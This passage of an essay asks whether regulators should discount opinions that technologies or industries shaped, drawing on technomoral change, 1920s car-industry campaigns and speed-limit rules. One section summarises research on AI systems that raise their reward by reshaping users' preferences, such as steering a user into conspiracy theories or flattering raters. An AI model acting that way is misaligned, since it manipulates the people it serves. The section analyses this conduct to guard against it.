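Every opinion has causes, so a regulator who discounts some opinions needs a rule for deciding which causes count. Based on the arguments so far, the regulator could discount opinions that depend on concealed influence (Colburn), opinions that come from a party with an interest in them (Galbraith), or opinions that people formed because they had no alternative (Elster).

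The philosopher John Christman proposed another test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He holds that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her judgement counts only if she is thinking reasonably clearly, is not deceiving herself, and is not under pressures that stop her from reflecting. A regulator applying this test would ask whether people would reject an opinion if they learned how they came to hold it.

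Imagine a town of 1,000 voters that is considering a limit on delivery drones. Before the drones came, 680 voters favoured such a limit. Now 460 do and 540 are opposed. The 220 who changed their minds did so for different reasons:

- Sixty believed the drone company's advertisements, which openly carried its name.
- Fifty listened to a residents' association that the company secretly funded, and would be angry to find out.
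- Ninety came to depend on drones when the last grocer retired and closed the shop. They know that this is why they changed their minds, and they do not mind.
- Twenty turned against the limit because newcomers to the town were campaigning for it. They would be embarrassed to admit this, and would drop their opposition if they thought about it.

The table shows whose opposition a regulator would disregard under each test.

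| Reason for the change | Voters | Concealment | Interested source | No alternative | Rejected on learning its history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open advertising | 60 | Count | Disregard | Count | Count |
| Secretly funded association | 50 | Disregard | Disregard | Count | Disregard |
| Closure of the shop | 90 | Count | Count | Disregard | Count |
| Dislike of newcomers | 20 | Count | Count | Count | Disregard |
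| **Opponents remaining** | **540** | **490** | **430** | **450** | **470** |

With 460 supporters, the limit passes under the interested-source and no-alternative tests but fails under the other two, so the regulator could get either result by choosing which test to use.

Each test also has its own weakness. If the advertisements truthfully said that drones bring urgent medicines in ten minutes, a regulator who disregards the 60 voters they persuaded also discards what those voters learned. A regulator who looks only for concealment will miss a company that openly dominates the debate by outspending everyone else. The no-alternative test could disqualify almost anyone in a remote village on almost any subject. Christman's test leaves the decision with the people concerned, but, as in Stockholm, they may not remember how their views changed. An influence that changes people deeply enough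 may also make them approve of the change. Christman's requirement of clear thinking is meant to prevent this, but someone then has to decide who is thinking clearly.

A fair regulator would also have to apply the chosen test to the limit's supporters. If a shopkeepers' association in the next town had persuaded 40 of them, the interested-source test would leave 420 supporters against 430 opponents, and the limit would fail after all.

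The secretly funded association is the strongest case for discounting, because three of the four tests agree about it, but discounting is also least necessary there, because holders of the present-opinion view would expose the funding and ask the town again. By assumption, the 50 voters would be angry, and if they all switched sides, the limit would pass by 510 to 490. The real disagreement between the two views is about the advertisements and the closed shop, where people already know what influenced them and the tests conflict.

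### What would replace the discounted opinion?

A regulator who disregards opinions the industry has shaped still has to decide about the drones. Counting only the remaining opinions would leave the decision to residents the industry had not influenced, and they have no special expertise. Defenders of discounting therefore usually rely on standards that do not depend on current opinion.

One option is to give residents a right to undisturbed sleep, so that a majority that has grown used to the noise cannot vote it away from a neighbour who still lies awake. But a housebound resident may claim a conflicting right to receive medicine at night, and the regulator then has to rank the two claims.

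A health standard would base the limit on the noise level at which drones begin to damage sleep or hearing. Researchers can measure this even if everyone in town says the noise does not bother them, much as a doctor could have examined the widows in Sen's example. Measurements cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, though. If a stricter limit would prevent two cases of heart disease a year but delay 300 urgent deliveries, someone still has to decide which matters more.

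Capability standards cover more than health. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Using her approach, the regulator would ask whether the town's residents can sleep, buy food without using a drone, and take part in the decision. The 90 residents who depend on drones may be content, but since the shop closed they can no longer buy groceries any other way. The regulator would take this loss into account, and could support a new shop without disregarding anyone's opinion.

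Critics call such standards paternalistic, meaning that the government interferes with people against their wishes, for their own good. Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to know what people really want applies here, and critics can also ask who wrote the list. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone with enough food may still choose to fast, and someone with a shop nearby may still order by drone. She also says her list can be revised through public debate.

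Another reply is that much regulation is not paternalistic. Delivery drones disturb people who never order anything, and limiting the noise protects them from their neighbours' choices. Bowles's point that one person's preferences can harm others supports such regulation, whoever created the preferences.

Discounting is also easier to defend when it applies to opinion used as evidence and not to votes. Waldron's argument for an equal say concerns who has the authority to decide. A regulator can respect that authority and still doubt that a favourable poll proves a product harmless, especially when the product's maker spent heavily to produce that opinion. The regulator could commission a noise study, publish the results, and leave the decision to the council or the voters.

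None of these replies covers a product that harms only users who understand the risk and have other options. A government that restricted such a product would be acting paternalistically and would have to defend that openly, even if advertising had made people want the product.

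## The case for governing how values form

Supporters of the formation view doubt that any opinion is free of influence. They therefore want governments to spend less effort on deciding whose opinions count and more on the conditions in which people form opinions, such as who informs them, what alternatives they have, and whether they can change their minds later.

In the town with the delivery drones, a council that held this view would have acted before the drones came, perhaps by making the company disclose whom it funds, or by allowing flights in only one district until residents had seen the results. It would not try to decide whether 60 voters should lose their say because an advertisement persuaded them.

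### How a new technology unsettles a moral routine

In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, the philosopher Swierstra (2013) studies how technology alters moral norms and values, which he calls technomoral change. He uses "morality" to mean the routines that people follow without thinking. Someone who has to deliberate before deciding not to kill an annoying colleague, for example, has already gone wrong. He uses "ethics" to mean the conscious argument that starts when a routine stops working. A new technology can unsettle a routine and start such an argument, and if people settle on an answer, it becomes a new routine.

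Organ transplants went through this cycle more than once. Surgeons could not take a vital organ from a living donor, but an organ was of little use once the donor's body had completely shut down. The concept of brain death resolved this conflict by letting doctors declare a patient dead while the heart was still beating. Then cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses immune reactions, turned transplants from an experiment into a standard treatment. Patients came to see a new organ as their right, and hospitals ran short of donors. Since the 1970s the Dutch have argued about whether to solve the shortage with technology, such as artificial organs, or with new norms, such as presuming consent or reserving organs for people willing to donate.

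Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, argue that it took the concept of brain death as well as the machines to change what people thought doctors could do to these patients. The concept became more widely accepted after a committee at Harvard Medical School reported in 1968. Keeping an old concept can prevent moral change. If people keep reserving moral rights for human beings, robots will not acquire such rights however capable they become. On the formation view, governments should therefore care who gets to define the terms of a debate, as well as what the law finally permits.

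Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which values pull on people with different strengths, and a technology can change the balance between them. Many Dutch family doctors used to discourage contraception because the available methods were unreliable, and a failure could lead to an abortion. The pill was reliable, so the same wish to prevent abortions became a reason to prescribe it.

Swierstra complains that promoters and opponents of a technology usually fail to consider that values themselves might need revising. Promoters promise that the technology will serve existing values, such as health, and opponents warn that it threatens them. Regulators add to the problem by concentrating on "hard" impacts, which are measurable harms with a clear cause, such as poisoning, and neglecting "soft" impacts on relationships, expectations and ideals. Swierstra wants researchers to write scenarios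 of how a technology might challenge current morals, and the public to discuss them before the technology is everywhere.

His account is weaker on power. He describes technology and morality as a married couple who cannot divorce and must learn from each other. The comparison leaves out the companies that profit from a particular outcome of the argument, which were Galbraith's main concern.

### Pistols, pills, meat and ploughs

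Swierstra's examples are mostly medical. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same process in four large changes in social morality, one of which is unfinished.

British gentlemen once defended their honour with swords, which took training that few people outside the aristocracy had. Pistols required less skill, and as they replaced swords during the eighteenth century, businessmen and tradesmen could fight duels too. Early pistols were so inaccurate that duels also became less deadly. By the mid-nineteenth century, duelling had fallen out of favour in Britain. Aristocrats had valued it partly because it was exclusive, and Hopster and colleagues suggest that the pistol contributed to its decline by opening it to the middle class. Robert Shoemaker, the historian whose research they rely on, disagrees. He found that the vast majority of London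 duellists were still gentlemen at the end of the eighteenth century, although the share of others had grown.

The pill is a clearer case of technology contributing to a moral change, but the new values also helped bring about the pill. The number of people using contraception worldwide rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent in the 2010s. The campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick had helped pay for the research behind the pill, and Sanger's movement wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy.

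Attitudes to meat are still unsettled. In a 2015 poll, nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in North America and Europe has risen steadily since the 1960s. Hopster and colleagues think a tasty and affordable substitute could change attitudes as well as diets, because people are more willing to condemn a practice when they can manage without it. Elster's fox, who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, might likewise admit they were sweet if he could.

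The evidence about ploughs is statistical and comes from the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with hoes and is harder to combine with childcare, so men did most of the farming in societies that used ploughs. Today, people whose ancestors ploughed have less equal gender norms, and fewer of the women have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The effect is small, but it remains after the economists allow for income, religion, family structure and other factors. Hopster and colleagues attribute its persistence to a "moral niche", surroundings in which some norms survive better than others. Institutions such as dowries grew up around the unequal norms and helped to preserve them after the original reason for them had gone.

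Nobody knows what the gender norms were before the plough arrived. We can tell from the data that two groups of societies diverged, but not where either began, so no government could restore the original values. Discounting industry influence would not help much either, because there is no plough industry.

Hopster and colleagues reject the idea that technology determines morality, and they decline to say whether the changes they describe were progress. Because they chose cases in which technology appeared to matter, their study shows several ways technology can contribute to moral change, but not how often it does.

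### When the standard changes along with the technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a society can avoid a technology's harms only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. Early on, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harms are known, industries and habits depend on the technology. He recommended making decisions that would be easy to correct.

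By the time a technology's effects are visible, the technology may have changed the values people use to judge whether those effects are harmful. This technomoral change makes it doubtful that people will recognise a harm when they see it, which is an assumption behind Collingridge's dilemma about knowledge and control.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, explored this difficulty through Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display that Google released to early users in 2013. They examined online discussions of the device and found people working out new meanings of privacy as they talked. Someone who had thought of privacy as keeping strangers out of their home or files might now have to decide whether it also meant not being filmed while chatting in a café. A survey a few years earlier could have shown that people valued privacy, but not what they would want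 it to mean once strangers wore cameras.

The two philosophers propose a modest kind of anticipation, in which researchers watch values change while a device is still new and rules are still easy to write, rather than predict the morals of the distant future. The method is limited because people who comment on gadgets online are not typical of the public, and early reactions may not last. Google stopped selling the glasses to consumers in 2015, so the objections had no time to fade the way opposition to driverless cars did in San Francisco.

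### An AI system that changes the person it serves

Computer scientists have put the same problem into mathematical form. Engineers often build AI systems to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores each action by how well it serves the user. They normally assume that the formula stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

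In the model, the user has a "cognitive state", written θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action's score, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, depends on that state, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. Each time the system acts, it can change both the world and θ. Under the model's definition, a system influences someone if θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

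They give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after *n* exposures is

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2).

The total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead will make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

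Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it. In a comparison of eight possible goals for such a system, each one either allowed objectionable influence or ruled out too much.

### One person, two selves

A simpler invented case shows why the choice is hard. Suppose a video app could change the tastes of a woman who loves reading. If the app leaves her alone, she will go on reading, and she would rate that life 6 out of 10 both now and in five years. If the app influences her, she will spend her evenings watching short videos. She would rate that life 2 now, but once her tastes had changed, she would rate it 9 and her old life still only 6.

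| | Score without influence | Score with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 6 | 2 |
| Later self | 6 | 9 |

If the earlier self decides, the app must leave her alone, because 2 is less than 6. This protects her from manipulation, but it also lets her present opinions override anything she might learn. Carroll and colleagues call this danger lock-in. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served his initial preferences would keep him one, and would draw him back if he drifted away. Such a system can also make people miserable. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

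If the later self decides, the app may go ahead, because 9 is more than 6. But the app helped shape the values she uses to decide. If it could turn her into someone who would give the videos 10, this rule would favour doing so even more strongly. Carroll and colleagues liken this to how developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery if it makes the rater happier with the answer.

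A compromise would be to average the two scores. If the later self's score has a weight of *w* and the earlier self's has a weight of 1 − *w*, influence wins when

2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* > 6,

which means when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. With equal weights the reader keeps her books, since the average falls from 6 to 5.5. As with the regulator who gave product users a reduced weight, whoever picks the number decides the outcome.

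The remaining option is to allow only changes that both selves accept. An app that moved the scores to 7 and 8 could go ahead, but one that moved them to 2 and 9 could not. This rule blocks the manipulation of the reader while still allowing some change in her tastes, and it does not require anyone to choose a weight.

The same numbers can fit a different story. A father refuses to speak to his gay son. An AI assistant could introduce him to other fathers who once felt the same, and within a year he would be reconciled with his son and ashamed of how he had behaved. The father now rates that future 2, but would rate it 9 once he had changed. If his present and future selves would both rate continued estrangement 6, the rule forbids the introduction. Many people would want to protect the reader and help the father, but a rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues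 make the same point about Bob, whose case can look quite different when the same mathematics is given a new story.

If a society applied the rule, each generation could veto the moral views of the next. Dutch religious leaders of the 1960s warned that the pill would encourage licentiousness, and they would have rated the sexual morality of the 1980s very low. Under the rule, their opposition would have kept the pill off the market, even if almost everyone later approved of the change.

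Carroll and colleagues' own version is even stricter, requiring every self the system could produce to rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Doing nothing always passes, and they acknowledge that in many settings nothing else would. Whether an action passes also depends on the estimate of what would happen without the system. If both of the father's selves would rate continued estrangement at only 1, then 2 and 9 are both improvements and the introduction is allowed.

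### Governing the path between the two selves

Kanwal and Tran build on this model, but they don't try to choose which self should decide. Their constructive alignment would govern the path a person's preferences take from one state to the next. They propose five limits on an AI system:

- It should not set people's momentary wants against their deeper commitments.
- People should still endorse the path when they look back on it.
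- The system should not move their preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not add to the factual errors on which their preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Let *g*(*t*) be the gap at time *t* between a person's preferences with the system and what they would have been under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

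*g*(1) + *g*(2) + … + *g*(*T*) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is a budget for total influence. Suppose the reader's liking for short videos would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale without the app, but rises to 22, 25 and 29 in three successive months. The gaps are 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16, so a budget of 15 would run out in the third month. A steady gap of 2 would exhaust the same budget in the eighth month. The measure therefore treats a small change that lasts as seriously as a larger one that soon fades.

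Kanwal and Tran add a second cap, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, however, it limits the size of the gap at any one time, so it would allow a sudden jump that was small enough. They also leave open the size of the budget, the choice of baseline and the best way to measure preferences.

Judging the path from its end raises the same worry as letting the later self decide, because the system may have produced the approval. The other limits are meant to compensate for this. An app that won the reader over with false claims about books would fail the limit on factual errors, even if she was pleased afterwards. The father's case is harder. A strict influence budget would protect his prejudice along with his other preferences, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction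 or violence. Making that exception requires someone to decide which preferences qualify.

### Who says what a good process is?

Critics can object that the formation view's use of the word "good" already assumes particular values. Testing whether people endorse a change on reflection favors those who prize reflection. A religious order that prizes obedience may think a novice who keeps reviewing her vows is already failing. People also probably learned to value open debate partly through printing and newspapers, so applying the formation view would mean judging today's technologies by values that earlier technologies helped to spread.

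One reply is to seek a weaker kind of agreement. In *Shaping Shared Values*, Miao and Pesch (2026) describe shared understanding as an agreement reached through a procedure, which people can challenge and revise and may endorse for different reasons. The religious order and its secular critics might both agree that a company should not lie to them, one because lying is a sin and the other because it reduces their autonomy. But Miao and Pesch also warn that such agreements often favour dominant groups, which can influence what people discuss and how they understand it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, media coverage of climate change fell sharply, although the climate had not become less important. A procedure open to everyone may still give some people much more influence than others.

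Another reply is that every view needs a standard. The present-opinion view depends on the value of giving everyone an equal say, and the discounting view depends on a test for bad influences. Kanwal and Tran accept that their five limits are moral choices and argue for stating them openly, so that others can dispute them. This answers the charge of concealment, but it means supporters of the formation view cannot claim to be neutral about values. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that a complete theory isn't necessary, since people generally manage without one when they help friends whose wishes are changing.

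A fair process could also produce cruel values. A town might debate openly, with accurate information and no company money, and still decide to drive out a minority. To prevent that, supporters of the formation view need rights or other limits on outcomes, which defenders of discounting already use.

### Four questions that divide the views

On the present-opinion view, an opinion counts the same whether or not the technology caused it. Regulators who discount opinions shaped by a technology need to know that it did shape them, because a regulator who corrects for an influence that never existed is ignoring voters. Supporters of the formation view want to know both whether the technology caused the change and how the change came about. A change that began with a social movement, as with the pill, may call for a different response from one that began with a concealed campaign.

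**Would people endorse it?** The present-opinion view treats current support as enough. Defenders of discounting reply that the reader's rating of 9 may show only how well the app worked. Supporters of the formation view would tell people how their views had changed, give them a real chance to go back, and then take their answer seriously.

If the reader returns to her books a month after the app closes, a regulator can roughly recover her earlier preferences by suspending the app and asking her again. If she does not, she may have discovered a pleasure she had missed, or she may have lost the patience for long books, and the persistence of the change alone does not show which. Lasting changes make early action more valuable, but that is also when regulators know least about a technology's effects, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

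**Can rule-makers measure and correct a shift in values?** Discounting and influence budgets both require an estimate of how far opinion has moved, but a rule against secret funding does not. Correction is also a form of influence, since a government campaign to restore the love of reading would try to change people's preferences just as the app did. If officials can neither measure a shift nor undo it, they may have to act on what people now say they want. A company that expects this has a reason to change people's minds before anyone records their original views.

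## Automobiles, street norms and speed limits

Nobody polled Americans about cars in 1920, so historians have to infer their views from court rulings, newspapers and letters. Norton (2007) uses such records in *Street Rivals* to argue that most city people then regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played in it and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. By 1930 most people agreed, some of them grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles. Norton attributes much of this change to car makers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom".

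### Blame for deaths in the street

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed were under 18, according to a University of Virginia (2006) article about his research.

Judges, juries and newspapers mostly blamed drivers. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists". A safety expert said in 1923 that the average juror made the car's owner pay, whoever was responsible for the accident. Speed limits reflected the same values. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was 10 miles per hour, about the pace of a horse-drawn vehicle.

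Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some people wanted the law to require governors, devices that prevent a car from going fast. In a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, although the speeds the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 mph.

These records come from people who sat in court, ran police forces or wrote to newspapers. They show that blaming the driver was a respectable and common view, but not what share of the public held it.

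### The Cincinnati vote

A petition and vote in Cincinnati offer more direct evidence of public opinion. In 1923, 42,000 people there, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Voters rejected the ordinance that November by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine.

The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large corporations. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined them. Supporters had $1,392.66, all from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a governor would not limit the speed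 of a car coasting downhill in neutral.

The petition gives some support to Norton's account. Many residents were apparently willing to give up a car's main advantage over a horse, and then a campaign with five times as much money persuaded the city otherwise. About 28,000 signatures did not turn into votes in favour. However, some signers may have stayed at home or been ineligible to vote, and signing a petition takes less conviction than voting for a law.

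Other historians think Americans rebuilt their cities around cars because they wanted what cars could do for them. John Rae wrote of a "love affair" with the motor vehicle, and Scott Bottles concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public had decided to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transport. The vote fits this account well. A short local campaign probably could not have created an 87 per cent majority among people who did not already like cars. Some of the campaign's arguments were sound, so voters may have learned from it. The industry's largest effort to change how people thought about pedestrians came after the vote, so it cannot explain the result.

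The Cincinnati vote on speed governors concerned only one device in one city. A resident could oppose governors and still believe that drivers should give way to children. No one in the city had lived with governors before the vote.

Motordom defeated the ordinance, but Norton argues that it was frightened enough to realize it would have to change people's ideas about what streets were for.

### How "jaywalker" spread

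A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. In 1911 the word could still mean a pedestrian who got in the way of other pedestrians. Drivers used it as a retort to people who called them "joy riders". In 1915 New York's police commissioner applied it to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, and the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

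Safety campaigns used ridicule to spread the word "jaywalker." In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of crowds. The next year, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable in the days of horses but was now dangerous. In New York, a clown let a slow-moving Model T hit him repeatedly.

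After the Cincinnati vote, the industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank accident forms. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent its statistics back for the papers to print. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used some form of "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected that the sudden talk of jaywalkers was a "smoke screen" for the industry.

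Norton's best evidence that publicity changed behaviour comes from Los Angeles. Pedestrians there had largely ignored police rules, painted crossings and warning signs. In January 1925 the city brought in a stricter traffic code, which the local automobile club promoted with nightly radio talks. At first the police seldom fined offenders, and instead blew whistles at them so that passers-by would turn and laugh. By the following winter, a reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals. But the police were making arrests by then, so publicity was not the only influence. The automobile club's leader, E. B. Lefferts, also admitted that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

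Fear also kept people out of the road. The Los Angeles code let pedestrians stop traffic at some crossings by raising a hand, but hardly anyone tried it because nobody believed the cars would stop. A person who stays on the pavement out of fear has changed her behaviour but not necessarily her values. If she later decides that the road was never a proper place for pedestrians, she is more like Elster's fox. Children had less to unlearn, and they were taught about road safety at school. In 1925 some 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a 12-year-old of jaywalking, and by the late 1920s the American Automobile Association was the leading provider of classroom safety lessons.

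Norton shows that the industry set out to change a norm and that the norm then changed, but he cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway. Ford alone sold 15.5 million Model Ts in the 19 years from 1908, and that many cars would have pushed pedestrians aside whatever pedestrians were called. Some restrictions also came before the industry's campaign. In 1917, Cincinnati confined pedestrians to pavements and crosswalks in return for low speed limits.

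The campaign probably had more influence on who took the blame. Pedestrians had their own insult, "jay driver", which appeared in newspapers and a stage sketch but never caught on. Norton thinks it failed partly because no group as powerful as the car industry promoted it, and partly because people found it hard to see the driver of a fast modern machine as a bumpkin.

### How drivers set the speed limit

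Once streets belonged mainly to cars, engineers began to use drivers' own habits to decide how fast cars should go. The method they adopted, the 85th percentile rule, has three steps:

1. Measure the speeds of vehicles on a stretch of road when traffic is light enough for drivers to choose their own pace.
2. Find the speed that 85 per cent of the vehicles do not exceed.
3. Round it to the nearest 5 mph and post that number as the limit.

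If 85 out of 100 cars travel at 43 mph or less, the posted limit will be 45 mph. This method assumes that most drivers are good judges of a safe speed and only the fastest few are reckless. The measurement leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and people who avoid the road because the traffic frightens them.

Faster driving can raise a speed limit, which can encourage even faster driving. Suppose a road has a limit of 35 mph and an 85th percentile speed of 39, and the rule sets the limit at that speed, rounded to the nearest 5 mph. The limit rises to 40. If drivers respond by going 4 mph faster, the 85th percentile speed becomes 43 and the limit rises to 45. If they speed up by another 4 mph, to 47, the limit stays at 45, which is 10 mph higher than at the start. If drivers had sped up by only 1 mph after the first change, the limit would have stayed at 40. The strength of the feedback loop therefore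 depends on how much drivers respond to signs. A wider road or quieter cars could start the limit rising again by encouraging faster driving.

McMurray (2025), in *Today's speed limits grew out of studies on rural roads*, describes a dispute over Mitchaw Road in Sylvania Township, Ohio, which passes two schools, a busy park and a home for older people. Residents complained for years about its 55 mph limit, and township leaders wanted 40 mph or less. At the leaders' request, the county's engineers studied the road and found that the 85th percentile rule called for 60 mph. The limit stayed at 55 only because that is the maximum Ohio law allows on that type of road.

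The rule measures what drivers do, not what people think is acceptable, so it does not follow the present-opinion view, although it may look democratic. In a survey the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published in 2019, about four in ten people admitted to driving at least 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, though about 90 per cent disapproved of it.

Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association, which campaigns for drivers, defends the rule on two grounds. He argues that a limit far below the usual speed increases the difference in speed between drivers who obey it and those who ignore it, which makes crashes more likely. He also thinks it unfair to build a road that encourages people to drive at 45 mph and then fine them for exceeding a posted limit of 30. The second argument is hard to dismiss, but it is also a reason to change the road.

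### From rule of thumb to safety standard

*The Eighty-Five Percent Solution*, a history of the 85th-percentile rule for setting speed limits, traces it to early traffic engineers who were preoccupied with moving more vehicles and meant it as a starting point. In 1938 two of its advocates, Harold Hammond and Franklin Kreml, assumed that 85 per cent of drivers were careful enough. They insisted that engineers check the result against accident records, but later writers increasingly left that step out. Engineers often trace the rule to work done decades later, a 1964 study by the federal researcher David Solomon, which found that vehicles travelling near the average speed were the least likely to crash. Solomon's evidence came from rural main roads, and later researchers suspect that errors in measuring speed made slow driving look more dangerous than it was.

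The case for the rule weakened again in 2017, when the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, published *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles*. According to Murphy's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule*, the board found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile speed is the one with the fewest crashes on all types of road. Federal guidance at the time said that limits should be within 5 mph of that speed. The board recommended deleting this guidance and requiring engineers to consider other factors that had been optional, according to a National Academies review.

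The Federal Highway Administration revised its national manual on road signs and signals in December 2023, and the final rule took effect the following month (Federal Register, 2023). On main roads in cities and suburbs, and on rural roads that serve as a town's main street, the new manual tells engineers not to use the 85th percentile speed without weighing other factors. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), the federal guide to the change, lists six factors to consider, which are the activity along the road, its physical features, whether the area is urban or rural, at least 12 months of crash reports, the spread of speeds, and trends from earlier speed studies. The revision also stressed that the 85th percentile "rule" had never been federal law (Streetsblog USA, *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's in the New MUTCD and What Isn't*, 2023).

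The government did not go as far as the board had asked. *Setting Speed Limits*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, explains that the within-5-mph guidance still applies to freeways, expressways and rural highways outside built-up areas. Engineers may use it only after considering the other factors and practical ways of slowing traffic.

Some states have loosened the 85th percentile rule more than others. In the 1980s every state used the 85th percentile speed as the basic factor in setting limits, according to a federal summary that the State of Maine reproduces. Nebraska DOT's *Speed Limits Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) told residents that this speed was the safest possible level for a limit. Texas DOT's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* calls setting limits at this speed good practice even where the road's implied design speed is lower. California now lets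 local governments depart from the rule if they can show a safety need. Ohio lets cities use the median speed instead where many people walk or cycle, which usually produces a lower limit but still bases it on how fast people drive.

The feedback loop can also lower speeds and limits. After Seattle lowered limits in a pilot programme, the 85th percentile speed fell by 7 per cent and serious injury crashes declined, according to the Vision Zero Network, a group that campaigns for safer streets. Slower driving would then support a lower limit even under the old rule. The Federal Highway Administration still advises that limits should seem reasonable to most drivers, but it tells places that want lower limits to slow traffic through engineering and other measures. That advice is close to the formation view because it implies that the road helps shape drivers' sense of a reasonable speed.

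### Do people judge cars by a different standard?

Some psychologists believe that car-centred surroundings have also changed what people consider acceptable. In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023) use that term for people's unconscious tendency to excuse in driving what they would condemn elsewhere. They randomly assigned 2,157 UK adults to respond to either statements about driving or matching statements about something else. Seventy-five per cent agreed that people should not smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 per cent agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes.

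*Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity* (Goddard, 2024) repeated the experiment with 403 American adults. The answers favoured cars on all five pairs of statements, although the gap on the last pair could have been due to chance when Goddard compared simple agreement and disagreement.

| Statement, in short | Agreed about cars (%) | Agreed about the alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People should not drive / smoke where others must breathe the fumes | 20 | 94 |
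| If a thief takes a car / belongings left on the street, the police should not be expected to act | 2 | 36 |
| Anyone who drives / works must accept the risk of serious injury | 75 | 34 |
| Society must accept the consequences of driving / drinking alcohol | 28 | 15 |
| A delivery driver / chef may bend a few rules | 9 | 6 |

In both experiments each person saw only one version. But Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025), in *Why do cars get a free ride?*, showed both versions to 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, who rated their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. They rated the statement against smoking 2.15 points higher than the one against driving. On an overall measure of pro-car bias, the British and Americans scored about the same and the Dutch significantly lower.

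The other pairs in that study gave less consistent results. People objected to loud music slightly more than to loud cars, and held operators of dangerous machinery slightly more responsible for harm than they did drivers. But two of the five pairs showed the opposite pattern. People were less fatalistic about deaths in traffic than about deaths from disease, and less willing to spend non-drivers' taxes on drivers than to spend non-cyclists' taxes on cyclists. Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related to one another, so they may not measure a single bias. A non-profit that wants to change how people think about transport crowdfunded the sample, but the data are public.

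People who do not rely on cars seem to make similar allowances for them, which is the most important result for regulators. Walker and te Brömmelstroet report this pattern from earlier research, and in their own study people's travel habits did not help to predict the bias. If a norm has spread to everyone, non-users make a poor baseline. A survey that compares them with users will show no gap, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the product changed nobody's values. A less troubling explanation is that people who never drive still depend on delivery vans, ambulances and lifts from friends, so they too have reasons to tolerate traffic.

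### Is it bias to prefer driving to smoking?

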